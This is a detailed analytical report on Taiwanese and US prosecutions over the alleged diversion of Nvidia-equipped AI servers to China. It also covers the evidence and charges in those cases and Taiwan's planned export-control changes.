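An employee who follows instructions does not betray the employer, so the breach-of-trust charge against Nvidia's or Supermicro's staff would fail on proof that their own company's management had knowingly approved a sale to China. Such proof would weaken the forgery charges less, because a false document that did not deceive one supplier could still mislead customs or the other supplier.

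What Supermicro's Wang allegedly knew does not count as the company's consent, because he had no authority to approve an illegal sale and, according to prosecutors, was taking money to hide it from those who did.

A company that knew the servers were going to China would face little risk of criminal prosecution in Taiwan. The Criminal Code punishes individuals, and a company can be a defendant only where another law provides for it. The Foreign Trade Act lets courts fine companies for crimes under Article 27, but that article did not cover the servers. The consequences would be much worse in the United States, where a company could face criminal charges for knowingly supplying the servers to China.

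Breach of trust requires intent, so Nvidia's statement that it found no sign Chang knew of the diversion matters. A manager who misjudged a data center and wrote a misleading email in good faith would be innocent. Prosecutors do not have to show that Chang was paid, because acting for someone else's unlawful gain is enough. But without a payment, they need other evidence of why an Nvidia manager would take the risk. Their strongest claim is that Chang knew the money came from a Chinese company and hid it.

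### The money taken from Albatron

The side case has a clearer victim because Albatron is publicly traded in Taiwan, so stripping it of assets harms outside shareholders. The Securities and Exchange Act punishes this more severely than ordinary breach of trust. According to 王, the three accused are Lu, Supermicro's Lin, and Ho, who ran the company Quintai. Focus Taiwan reported that four false invoices accounted for the missing NT$39.16 million.

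A false invoice takes money out of a company by billing it for goods or services that the supplier never delivered. Someone inside the company approves the bill, and the company records the payment as an ordinary expense. The four invoices averaged nearly NT$9.8 million. An auditor could look for the delivery notes, ask who had received the goods, and trace where the money went from the supplier's account.

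Lu's job title matters because the Act applies to directors, supervisors and managers. Early reports called Lu a vice president, but 王 and 葉 both say general manager, which the Act plainly covers. Lin and Ho held none of these posts at Albatron, so prosecutors again have to treat them as joint offenders.

The NT$39 million allegedly taken from a distributor is almost eight times the NT$5 million threshold. If the court accepts the charge, the base sentence is three to ten years in prison. The defendants could face a longer sentence for taking that money than for a server trade that allegedly earned NT$675 million. The difference reflects what Taiwanese law protected at the time, and it gave prosecutors strong leverage over Lu, who was accused in both matters.

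### Sentences, confessions and defenses

王 reported that prosecutors asked the court to sentence Chang and three other defendants to five years in prison, the most the law allows for breach of trust. They called Chang the central figure in the servers' release. They said Chang had played down the details of the order and tried to shift the blame, which suggests Chang did not confess. Chang has made no known public statement, and the fullest defense so far has come from Nvidia.

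According to 王, Ho and Lu, by contrast, admitted everything and cooperated, and prosecutors asked the court for leniency. Under Article 171, a defendant who confesses during the investigation and hands over all the proceeds gets a reduced sentence, and one whose confession also leads investigators to accomplices can have it cut by as much as half. That could lower the three-year minimum to eighteen months. Taiwanese courts can suspend sentences of up to two years, so Ho and Lu might avoid prison on the securities charge.

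If Lu's cooperation extends beyond Albatron to the export scheme, the court will hear from someone who arranged the payment, attended the inspection and allegedly helped find Chinese buyers. Judges should treat such testimony with care, because Lu gains from pleasing the prosecutors. Taiwan's Code of Criminal Procedure bars convictions based only on the confession of a defendant or an accomplice, so the email, the bank records and the figures for the site's power supply would have to support Lu's testimony.

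Press accounts of the charges differ. The Associated Press wrote that prosecutors charged nine people "for illegally exporting" the servers, which describes the alleged conduct rather than the offense. TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales* listed illegal exports and embezzlement of more than US$1 million, and gave a maximum sentence of six years. "Embezzlement" is a loose term for the Albatron case. None of the offenses charged carries a six-year maximum, though a court could reach that total by combining sentences for someone convicted in both cases. 王's figure of five years is more reliable because it matches the statute. 葉 attributed breach of trust and forgery to all nine defendants, although the ninth is charged only in the side case.

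A five-year sentence is light given the money involved. A July magazine investigation by 三立新聞網 (SETN), *輝達內鬼現形1／走私毒品判死盜賣晶片判5年 黑幫棄毒賣AI晶片狂削百億*, contrasted it with up to 20 years for chip smuggling in the United States and the death penalty that drug traffickers can face in Taiwan. It claimed that Taiwanese gangs had moved from drugs into chips for this reason. That claim is hard to verify, but a link between the two trades is plausible, since SETN reported in August that the server case had grown out of a drug investigation.

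The threat of losing the profit may deter smugglers more than the prison term. Prosecutors say the other Chen, the fugitive, completed the sales that produced the profit. Taiwanese courts can confiscate criminal proceeds even when they cannot try the person who earned them, but they first have to find the money. If the Chinese customers paid into accounts abroad, a Taiwanese court may not be able to seize it.

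TaiwanPlus reported in August that several suspects were in custody. Taiwanese law limits detention during a first trial to nine months for offenses this serious, so if the court had not reached a verdict by around late May 2027, it would have to release anyone still held.

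## Changing Taiwan's export controls

None of the charges in Keelung is for exporting the servers. A new law cannot change that, because Taiwan punishes people only for acts that were already crimes when they committed them. But the government wants prosecutors to be able to charge people for the export itself in future cases. In October 2026, economy minister Kung Ming-hsin confirmed a plan to add AI servers and advanced chips to Taiwan's list of controlled goods. Sending them to China without a permit would then be a crime. As of December 8, the ministry had not announced the text of the listing or a date for it.

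| Measure | Status on December 8, 2026 | Effect on someone selling B300 servers to China |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment for China | Law | None |
| Listing of Huawei and SMIC (June 2025) | Law | Permit needed to sell to those two companies, with administrative penalties |
| US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (February 2026) | Signed | None directly, but it commits the government to tighter controls |
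| New Article 13-2 of the Foreign Trade Act | Drafted by legislators | Up to 10 years in prison |
| Adding AI servers and advanced chips to the controlled goods | Announced by the minister | Up to five years in prison |

### Six months of announcements

Bloomberg made the plan public in June, in a report that the Taipei Times carried. Its sources said Taiwan would probably restrict chips above a certain processing power, as the United States does, for every customer in China. They said that Taipei had not decided how much of the American policy to adopt, and that senior officials on both sides still had to approve a deal.

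The economy ministry responded on the evening of June 9 and also published an updated list of foreign organizations of concern, according to TechNews. On June 17 Kung told legislators that the ministry had already begun amending the relevant law and would move quickly, but first had to consult the security, science and finance authorities, TechNews reported. Kung also said that Taiwan's existing controls followed the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to SETN. This is an agreement among about 40 countries on which military and dual-use goods to control. Its members decide by consensus and include Russia, so it is poorly suited to restrictions that mainly serve American policy toward China.

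By July 1 the minister sounded more cautious. Kung promised to review the 12 kinds of equipment whose export to China is controlled and to add more as needed, but said amending the law required further study, the Central News Agency reported.

Kung made the firmest commitment on October 16, telling Bloomberg that the ministry would list AI servers and advanced chips and that violations would be criminal. He gave no start date, according to the Liberty Times' *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實* (2026). On December 6 the ministry again said it was studying the matter. It did not say in its statement what the expansion would cover, and it did not answer questions from the news agency AFP, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*. Two days later Kung said that officials had tightened their work, from exporter briefings to border inspections, and would severely punish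 illegal transshipment, Taiwan's Public Television Service (PTS, 2026) reported in *經濟部擬擴大高階晶片出口管制*.

The December statements do not withdraw the October plan. But the ministry said in June that it was already amending the law, and six months later it was still discussing the measures with companies, so the October announcement is weak evidence that a listing is close.

### Two lists have to change

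Under Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act, the government decides by public notice which goods are strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) and which destinations are restricted areas. The prison term applies only to shipments of SHTC to restricted areas. The ministry therefore has to change both lists to make exporting a B300 server to China a crime.

Taiwan's list of controlled goods needs an entry based on AI performance, because the speed test it takes from the European Union appears to miss the B300. The B300 scores about 54,000 on the total processing performance scale, so Taiwan would cover it by adopting the US threshold of 4,800, or even one ten times as high. If the list also covered any server containing a listed chip, customs officers would not have to calculate the performance of the whole machine.

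China's entry on the list of restricted areas covers only the 12 kinds of equipment and needs to be broader. If the ministry added AI servers to the SHTC list but left China's entry unchanged, a seller who shipped one to Shanghai without a permit would still face only administrative penalties, with a fine of at most NT$3 million.

China's entry used to be broader. At a press conference in June, the Economic Democracy Union, a Taiwanese civic group, said the government had made China a restricted area in 2002 and loosened the rule in 2012 to help negotiate a services trade agreement with Beijing. *綠委偕民團再批經部未處理晶片走私制度漏洞* (Newtalk, 2026) also quoted Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), as saying that the list of controlled goods had grown to more than 10,000 items while the number restricted for China remained at 12. Restoring the old entry would close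 most of that gap, but it might not have helped with the B300, because no item on the goods list clearly covers that chip.

Once both lists covered AI servers, an exporter without a permit could face up to five years in prison, a fine of about US$92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The fine, about NT$3 million, is the same as today's administrative maximum and less than a third of the alleged profit on a single server, so the main change would be the threat of prison.

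### What a listing would have done to the 130 servers

The alleged exports began in 2026, so the new rules would have had to be in force by the start of that year to cover them all. The plan first became public in June, after the last shipment had been stopped. If the rules had been in place in time, their effect would have depended on the route:

| Servers | Route | Crime under the planned listing? |
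|---|---|---|
| 16 | Directly to China | Yes, once they left Taiwan without a permit |
| 50 | Through Indonesia | Yes, if the exporter already intended them for China when they left Taiwan |
| 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong | Yes, on the same condition |
| 56 | Declared for Japan and stopped in Taiwan | Probably not |

The 16 direct shipments are the easiest to prosecute. Prosecutors would need to show what was in the crates, that the exporter had no permit, and that the people responsible knew where the servers were going.

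For the other 58 deliveries, a defendant could say that they exported the machines to Indonesia or Japan and that someone else later decided to sell them to China. The alleged export plan of July 2025 would help to disprove this claim. According to Newtalk, Chung also pointed out that existing regulations treat some exports to unrestricted countries as exports to a restricted area if they do not meet certain conditions. But a clear rule on transshipment would be better than relying on a court to apply that provision to AI servers.

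Taiwanese law generally treats Hong Kong separately from mainland China, while US export controls treat them as one destination. If a new Taiwanese notice named only the mainland, prosecutors who could trace a server only as far as Hong Kong might be unable to prove that it was exported to a restricted area.

Taiwan punishes an attempted crime only where the law specifically provides for it, and Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act has no such provision. The group whose 56 servers got as far as a Keelung warehouse before customs stopped them might therefore have committed no offense under that article. Prosecutors would still need the forgery charges for that shipment, or the legislature would have to make attempts punishable.

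The listing would not have covered the sale to Flying Tiger either, because on paper it was a domestic sale. Once the servers left, prosecutors could have charged Chang, the Nvidia manager, as an accomplice without showing that Nvidia suffered a loss. They would still have had to prove that Chang knew about the plan, which Nvidia disputes.

The listing might have done more to prevent the exports than to punish them. Exporters who honestly declared AI servers bound for Indonesia or Japan would have needed a permit, so customs could have stopped the earlier shipments the same way it stopped the last one. But smugglers could respond by describing the servers as something else, as prosecutors say this group did, and customs officers would still have to open the crates to find them.

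### A public notice or a new law

Chung and other DPP legislators want to write the restriction into the Foreign Trade Act itself. SETN reported that Chung proposed in July to require permits for exporting specified chips, and products made with them, to China, using the rules for protected wildlife as a model. The bill would add Article 13-2 to the Act, after the wildlife rules in Article 13-1.

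The bill covers certain chips, key materials for making them, components and manufacturing equipment. Anyone who exported these to China without permission, including by sending or reselling them through a third country, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million. These terms come from the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *台灣討論擴大先進半導體對中國大陸出口管制* (2026), which cites Taiwan's United Daily News. PTS independently reported the higher penalties and the transshipment clause, and added that courts would have to confiscate illegal gains.

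Confiscation would matter more than the fine. If the alleged profit of US$21.2 million is accurate, the bill's maximum fine of about US$312,500 would take about 1.5 percent of it, and the maximum under the ministry's plan would take less than half a percent.

At a legislative hearing on November 2, experts disagreed about whether the bill was necessary. Lin Chin-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, said the ministry could achieve the same purpose by publishing a separate list of high-tech goods for mainland China. Other scholars also preferred a notice because officials could update it more easily, according to PTS. The trade administration similarly said that the Act already authorized it to set the lists, but that it would respect the legislature's decision.

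A notice is also easier politically. The DPP holds the presidency but lacks a legislative majority, so its bill needs opposition votes. The ministry can issue a notice without those votes. That makes it harder to blame the delay on the legislature, although the longer sentences would still require an amendment.

Lin's separate list for China would spare exporters a lot of paperwork. Exporters need a permit to ship SHTC to any destination, so adding AI servers to the general list would mean permits for the many servers that Taiwan ships to American data centers. The ministry could reduce that burden with permits that cover many shipments to a trusted customer.

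But a China-only list would work less well against the method this group allegedly used. Customs held the last 56 servers by asking for a permit for a shipment declared for Japan. If only exports to China needed permits, an exporter could declare Japan and avoid the requirement. For this kind of smuggling, the general list seems worth the extra paperwork, provided the ministry can process ordinary applications quickly.

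### Controlling the servers before export

In July the legislature's legal bureau, which advises lawmakers, argued that controls should apply earlier to stop SHTC from leaving by indirect routes, the Epoch Times reported. The Keelung case supports that argument because customs officers had no routine way to learn that Flying Tiger had promised to keep the servers in Taiwan.

Taiwan could control the servers earlier by making the seller register each domestic sale with the ministry, giving the serial numbers, the buyer and the installation address. The buyer would then have to report any resale or move. With such a register, an inspector could have visited Chief Telecom after the first two servers were delivered and asked where the next 64 would go. Customs officers could have checked any export application against the register without calling Supermicro.

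Registration would burden domestic buyers who never export anything, and a corrupt employee could still enter a false address. It would also require officials who understand data centers. Limiting it to servers as powerful as the B300 would keep the number of sales manageable, and sellers already collect most of the information in end-user statements.

### The trade agreement and American rules

Taiwan is acting now mainly because of its February 2026 trade agreement with the United States, under which Washington cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent in return for investment in American technology and other concessions. Kung said in October that Taiwan had "made quite some commitments" in the agreement and that some of its controls would therefore match American ones, according to Tom's Hardware.

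Ministry officials say Taiwan has committed to additional measures to keep advanced chips and related equipment from countries of concern, export-control regulations consistent with US rules, and effective enforcement. The planned listing would help with all three, but Taiwan could still choose how closely to follow Washington under these commitments.

Chuang reported in November that the ministry wanted to align Taiwan's regulations with the US foreign direct product rule. Taiwan can already control a server leaving Keelung because it has authority over its own exports. Copying the US rule's international reach would matter for later steps, such as a resale from Indonesia to China. A Taiwanese court could then have grounds to punish that resale, though investigators would still need to obtain evidence and suspects from abroad.

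Aligning with US rules could also change which buyers Taiwan's controls cover. The US restrictions apply to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever those companies are located. Bloomberg described Taiwan's plan as covering customers in China, which might leave out a Chinese company's subsidiary in Tokyo. To match the US restrictions, Taiwan would need to control sales based on the buyer's ownership as well as its location.

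Matching US rules automatically would create a different problem, because those rules change often. The US loosened its policy on the H200 in January 2026 and left the AI Diffusion Rule unenforced for eighteen months before withdrawing it. Taiwanese exporters should not have to guess whether a US decision to stop enforcing a rule also applies in Taiwan.

In Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026), a Taiwan-based researcher recommended that Taiwan review the organizations the United States listed before 2022 to find gaps in its own list, rather than automatically adopt every American designation. This seems sensible because Taiwan could act on older American warnings it had missed while still judging each company for itself. However, the review would have done little against Flying Tiger's alleged route, because a company on neither list can still buy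 servers for a listed one.

Taiwan could cooperate with other countries without signing another formal agreement or joining an international export-control group. At the November hearing, Hsueh Ching-wen of National Chengchi University recommended technical cooperation, according to PTS. Exchanging serial numbers with Japanese customs, for example, would address a specific weakness in this case.

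### Taiwan's own security interest

Besides American pressure, Taiwan has its own security reason for this policy, because computers it supplied could help China design weapons to use against it. In 2021 The Washington Post reported that China had used a supercomputer with TSMC-made chips to simulate hypersonic missiles, an episode the Economic Democracy Union cited in June.

American officials had told Taipei for years that Huawei was helping the Chinese military. In June 2025 President Lai Ching-te's government reached the same conclusion and listed Huawei and SMIC, which showed that Taiwan was willing to restrict major Chinese customers.

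Taiwan has also been much tougher on technology theft than on hardware exports. In April 2026 a court sentenced an engineer at the equipment maker Tokyo Electron to ten years in prison for stealing TSMC's data, the Taipei Times reported. Stealing trade secrets differs from exporting a finished server, and the data may be more valuable in the long run, but it is hard to see why exporting powerful AI servers to China should carry no prison term.

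### What it would cost the server industry

The planned listing would take little lawful business from Taiwanese companies in China, because US rules already prohibit them from selling B300 servers there without a license. The larger drawbacks would be delays to other exports, more checks on customers, and possible retaliation from Beijing.

A US licensing rule that took effect in November gives some idea of the delays. The server maker Gigabyte has paused some orders for Southeast Asia while it waits for export licenses, according to the Taiwanese outlet SunMedia's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制* (2026), which summarizes reports in the Taipei Times. The region accounts for 20 to 25 percent of Gigabyte's server business, though the company says demand has not fallen. Taiwan has not yet added its own licensing requirement. If it did, the same shipments would also need a Taiwanese permit, unless the ministry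 accepted a US license as sufficient evidence.

Acer's chairman told PTS that the changes should have little effect on companies that already check their customers. Industry representatives also suggested an official certification for supply chains without Chinese involvement. This could help small exporters show they are trustworthy, but a certificate based only on a company's records could have the same weakness as the whitelist that Flying Tiger allegedly got onto.

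The government is wary because so much of the economy depends on this industry. It expects the economy to grow 13.28 percent in 2026, the fastest rate in 48 years, largely because of demand for AI hardware. Taiwan's main stock index fell 5.1 percent on December 7, the first trading day after Nvidia disclosed its review of Taiwanese shipments, according to *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026). Because the fall followed bad news about Nvidia, it is little evidence of the harm a Taiwanese permit requirement would do, but it helps explain why officials want to consult companies before they act.

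According to Stan, the Financial Times also reported that Nvidia had asked server manufacturers in Taiwan to pause deliveries. Two of them, Asus and Compal, replied that business was normal. On December 8 Kung said that the ministry had heard of no delays, and that at least the American side had not reported any. His statement offers limited reassurance, because the ministry would not necessarily hear about a pause requested by Nvidia.

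### Beijing's response

After Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in 2025, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Taiwan's government of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US" at the expense of Taiwan's interests. On October 28, 2026, China's Taiwan Affairs Office said that attempts to suppress Chinese technology companies were the real source of risk to the global chip supply chain, according to Sputnik. It called on companies on both sides of the Taiwan Strait to work together.

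This complaint is partly right. Export controls divide supply chains, and Chinese companies have good reason to replace suppliers that a government may cut off. But Beijing has also pressed its own companies to buy domestic chips, so Washington and Taipei are not solely responsible for the division.

Chinese retaliation is a more practical worry. More than 80 percent of Taiwan's exports to China are chips and parts for information and communications products, SunMedia reported. Most would fall far below the threshold for an advanced AI chip, but Beijing could punish that trade anyway. In April 2026 it introduced rules for retaliating against foreign sanctions beyond its borders. Wu Chia-hsun of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, warned that the conflict between Taiwanese and Chinese law could expose Taiwanese engineers in places such as Shanghai to enforcement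 and restrictions on leaving China. A company could therefore put its staff in China at risk by obeying a Taiwanese export ban.

### The South African precedent

In 2025 Taiwan restricted chip exports to South Africa during a dispute over the location of its de facto embassy there, but reversed the decision two days later. Foreign minister Lin Chia-lung said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to use semiconductors as a weapon, though it would have to respond if others harmed its interests. Beijing criticized the restrictions.

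The episode suggests that Taipei can act quickly when it wants to, but may be reluctant to keep controls that cause diplomatic problems. China could cause far more trouble than South Africa. Ministers could withdraw a listing made by public notice just as easily, which is a reason to prefer the more durable restriction in the legislators' bill.

But South Africa is an imperfect comparison. Taiwan used the restrictions there as a bargaining tool in a dispute about its diplomatic status, while the planned controls on China have a military purpose and American support. The Huawei and SMIC listing is a closer comparison, and Taiwan kept it despite Beijing's objections. Withdrawing a broader listing would also break commitments to Washington, which could put the 15 percent tariff rate at risk.

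## The suspected Thai route and the checks made after delivery

Taiwan's planned permits would apply when a server leaves the island. In the American case against Supermicro's co-founder, the servers allegedly left Taiwan for a real buyer in Southeast Asia, which then sent them on to China. US prosecutors say that when inspectors came to check, the defendants had filled the buyer's warehouses with replicas. The case therefore bears on how well a seller or a government can check on servers after delivery.

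### What the US indictment alleges

Prosecutors filed the indictment against three defendants on March 17, 2026, and it became public two days later, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71, co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and led business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, worked in the Taiwan office. Prosecutors describe him as a general manager, while Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) describes him as a sales manager. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

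The indictment calls the buyer "Company-1". Liaw and Steven Chang allegedly told its executives which servers to order. Supermicro often assembled the machines in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there. Company-1 then used a logistics firm to repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Prosecutors say false documents convinced Supermicro that Company-1 was the end user. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, and nobody involved had a US license to send them to China.

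The US Department of Justice says Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in total in 2024 and 2025, though news reports often give that figure as the value of the smuggled goods. The department's firmest figure for diversion is at least $510 million, for American-assembled servers that went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

Neither figure comes with a server count. At US$312,000 each, the price in the Taiwanese case, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,000 servers. The Department's announcement quoted an FBI official who spoke of "hundreds of servers", which seems far too few. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the version from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, quotes the same official as mentioning only "significant quantities".

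The busiest weeks came just before May 13, 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to require licenses for many more countries. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a text from Liaw to a Company-1 executive: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The text is weak evidence of a crime because honest buyers had the same reason to hurry.

Two later exchanges look worse for Liaw. In March 2025 the executive sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally". Liaw allegedly reassured the executive and went back to discussing orders. In August a broker sent Liaw a government press release about further arrests. According to the indictment, Liaw replied with a row of sobbing-face emojis and kept working with the other two defendants. A jury could still decide that Liaw was worried about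 the industry in general, but the messages make it hard to argue that the risk of diversion never came up.

### Charges and pleas

Each defendant faces three conspiracy charges. The most serious, conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, carries up to 20 years in prison. Conspiring to smuggle goods out of the United States and conspiring to defraud the US government carry up to five years each.

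Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1 (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026) and is free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware. Judge Edgardo Ramos first set the trial for November 2, 2026. In June it was postponed to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer told the court that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro. Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* that the company's response could include documents that help the defense.

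Sun also pleaded not guilty at first, but on October 8 changed that plea and admitted four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) wrote in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the guilty plea was part of a deal and that the court will sentence Sun in September 2027.

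Sun's sentencing will come six months after Liaw's trial is due to start, so prosecutors could call Sun as a witness first. It is not publicly clear whether Sun has agreed to testify. The plea makes it much harder to argue that no diversion took place, but prosecutors still have to prove Liaw's part in it.

Bloomberg wrote in May that Steven Chang, the fugitive, had also pleaded not guilty. This was probably a mistake, since Constantin reported in October that Chang had not appeared in court.

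Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. But according to *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026), the grand jury subpoena also covers the company's compliance program and internal controls, and Supermicro has received subpoenas and inquiries from the Securities and Exchange Commission, BIS and foreign authorities.

Supermicro pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai, and paid about $455,000 in fines and settlements to three government departments. Prosecutors did not accuse Liaw in that case. The case is weak evidence of what anyone at Supermicro knew in 2025, but it means the company had known since 2006 how a foreign middleman can hide the real buyer.

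### Bloomberg's report on OBON and Alibaba

In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Company-1 is OBON Corp., a little-known Bangkok firm, and that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of several final customers. The Star carried the full report as *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026).

| Claim | Who makes it | Response |
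|---|---|---|
| Company-1 passed Supermicro servers on to China | US prosecutors, in the indictment | Sun has pleaded guilty, and Liaw denies the charges |
| Company-1 is OBON | Anonymous sources | Bloomberg could not reach OBON |
| Some of the servers went to Alibaba | Anonymous sources | Alibaba denies any involvement |

The indictment names neither company, and US authorities have not publicly accused either of wrongdoing. The prosecutors, BIS and a Thai government spokesperson declined to comment on the report.

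Import records provide some independent support for the claim about OBON. Bloomberg compared the indictment with records from Big Trade Data, a data company. OBON's imports under the trade code for AI servers fell steeply around October 2024, when Supermicro paused shipments to Company-1. They picked up again in 2025, climbed sharply in April and May, and then slowed. This pattern closely matches the indictment's account of Company-1.

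OBON's public plans are also hard to reconcile with purchases on this scale. In May 2024, it announced that it would put Nvidia servers in a small data center in Bangkok. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 8,000 of them would need roughly 80 megawatts, not counting cooling. OBON might have bought servers to resell to other Thai companies, which would explain the difference without smuggling, but Company-1 allegedly told Supermicro that it would use the servers itself.

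The import records stop at the Thai border, so the claim about Alibaba depends entirely on the anonymous sources, who may have seen evidence that prosecutors have not published. Alibaba told Bloomberg that it had no business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or any brokers in the indictment, and that it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. Quartz (2026) noted that Alibaba gave Reuters a similar answer. Alibaba is known to rent computing power abroad, which US rules generally allowed when Bloomberg published its report. Evidence that its engineers had used Nvidia chips in Thailand would therefore not show that it had received smuggled ones.

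The report was awkward for Thailand because OBON had helped create Siam AI, the country's main effort to build its own AI cloud and Thailand's first official Nvidia cloud partner. Siam AI's chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, who had run OBON until at least May 2024, told Bloomberg Siam AI was not involved. The company later said it complied fully with US export rules and did not share an office with OBON. Bloomberg's sources did not accuse Siam AI of smuggling, though one said it had bought servers from OBON.

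### Action since the report

In late August 2025, before the investigation was publicly known, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. The request was the most direct American measure, and it was still in effect when prosecutors filed the indictment.

Washington had planned or considered controls on chip shipments to Thailand three times by May 2026 without putting any into effect. It then imposed them through the November 2026 rule, which requires a license for most sales to Thai companies. Within a week, Dell and Supermicro had told buyers in Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia that their orders would not ship, according to three people cited by the Financial Times. *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes that report, adds that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks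 AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) says that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. By December 5 the halt had spread beyond the region, according to Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026).

The halt hurts honest Thai buyers as well as any smugglers, and it can't recover servers that left Thailand in 2025. Thai authorities have not announced charges against OBON. If the company declared its imports and exports truthfully, it may not have broken Thai law.

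Another American case involved Thailand, but the seller's checks stopped those deals. According to the Department of Justice, a defendant surnamed English ordered servers in October 2023 in the name of a Thai company. The chip designer could not verify who would use the chips in 600 of the servers, and the sale fell through. An order for 500 servers in April 2024 also fell through, although English had signed a certificate naming a second Thai company as the end user. The designer could refuse to sell until someone showed that the Thai user was real, without having to prove that the servers were bound for China.

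### How the American and Taiwanese cases differ

| | US case | Keelung case |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 to 2025 | February 2025 to May 2026 |
| Servers | About $2.5 billion worth bought, at least $510 million worth diverted | 130 approved, worth about $41 million, of which 74 reached China |
| Chips | H100, H200 and B200 | B300 |
| Place of assembly | Often the United States | Not publicly stated |
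| Declared user | A company in Southeast Asia | A company in Taiwan |
| Main charges | Conspiracy to break export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the government | Breach of trust and forgery |
| Longest sentence on one main charge | 20 years | Five years |
| Accused insiders | A co-founder and a manager at Supermicro | One manager at Nvidia and two at Supermicro |

Company-1's purchases were worth about 60 times as much as the whole Taiwanese order. Even the $510 million that allegedly went to China in a few weeks was about 22 times the value of the 74 servers in the Keelung case.

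The American case is legally simpler for the servers that Supermicro built in the United States. Prosecutors don't need the foreign direct product rule for these servers, and they can also charge a conspiracy to smuggle goods out of the country. Unlike prosecutors in Taiwan, they can base their case on the forbidden export itself.

The insiders' alleged roles also differ. Managers in the Keelung case allegedly helped an outside buyer get through a review, while the accused in the New York case include a member of Supermicro's board who allegedly told the buyer what to order. A compliance officer may find it harder to refuse a director than a salesperson.

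There is no public evidence that the two schemes were connected. Both involved Supermicro servers that passed through Taiwan, but Supermicro is one of the largest makers of such machines and sells them to many honest customers. Steven Chang worked in the same Taiwan branch as Wang and Lin, the two managers indicted in Keelung, so they may well have known each other. That would not show that they worked together.

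The matching order sizes are also weak evidence of a connection. One of Liaw's texts mentions 512 B200 chips, which would fill 64 servers, and two of the Taiwanese deliveries were for 64 servers each. But both numbers are powers of two, which computer engineers favor, and both are common sizes for a group of AI servers.

The dates make it unlikely that Chinese buyers turned to Flying Tiger because BIS had cut off Company-1. BIS asked for its hold in late August 2025, while the Keelung prosecutors say the Taiwanese group had got onto the whitelist by February and had an export plan by July. A shared broker, Chinese customer or bank account would be much better evidence of a link, and investigators in either country could find one in the records they have seized.

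### What the dummy servers show about audits

After delivery, a seller can send an auditor to count its servers and compare their serial numbers with its sales records. The US government can also send an officer to carry out what BIS calls a post-shipment verification. Company-1 allegedly used the same fakes to prepare for both kinds of visit.

Supermicro's compliance team began an audit and paused shipments in October 2024, after sales to Company-1 had grown quickly. According to the indictment, Steven Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor from within Supermicro and helped produce false leases showing enough data-center space for the servers. The team paused shipments again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold. According to NonPro Archive, Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get such holds removed.

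The team ordered another review for August 2025. To prepare for it, Sun allegedly planned for about 100 workers, forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. The defendants placed non-working replicas of the servers in Supermicro boxes. Gerut puts the number of replicas in the hundreds, while the US Department of Justice says there were thousands.

During the audit, one of Supermicro's compliance staff was allegedly elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. Sun then told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. According to the indictment, Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

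In May, Fortune (2026) quoted the commentator Rybicki as saying that the compliance function had apparently failed to detect the scheme. That is a little unfair to the people who stopped shipments twice and asked for a third check. They suspected the right customer, but the people they relied on to investigate were allegedly part of the scheme or easy to distract.

The most obvious warning sign was that the servers were in warehouses. At US$312,000 each, 2,107 servers would be worth about $657 million. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so an honest buyer would want them running as soon as possible. Running them would take about 21 megawatts before cooling, more than twice the level at which BIS's 2025 guidance recommends additional scrutiny. An auditor could have asked where that electricity would come from and called the data center to confirm.

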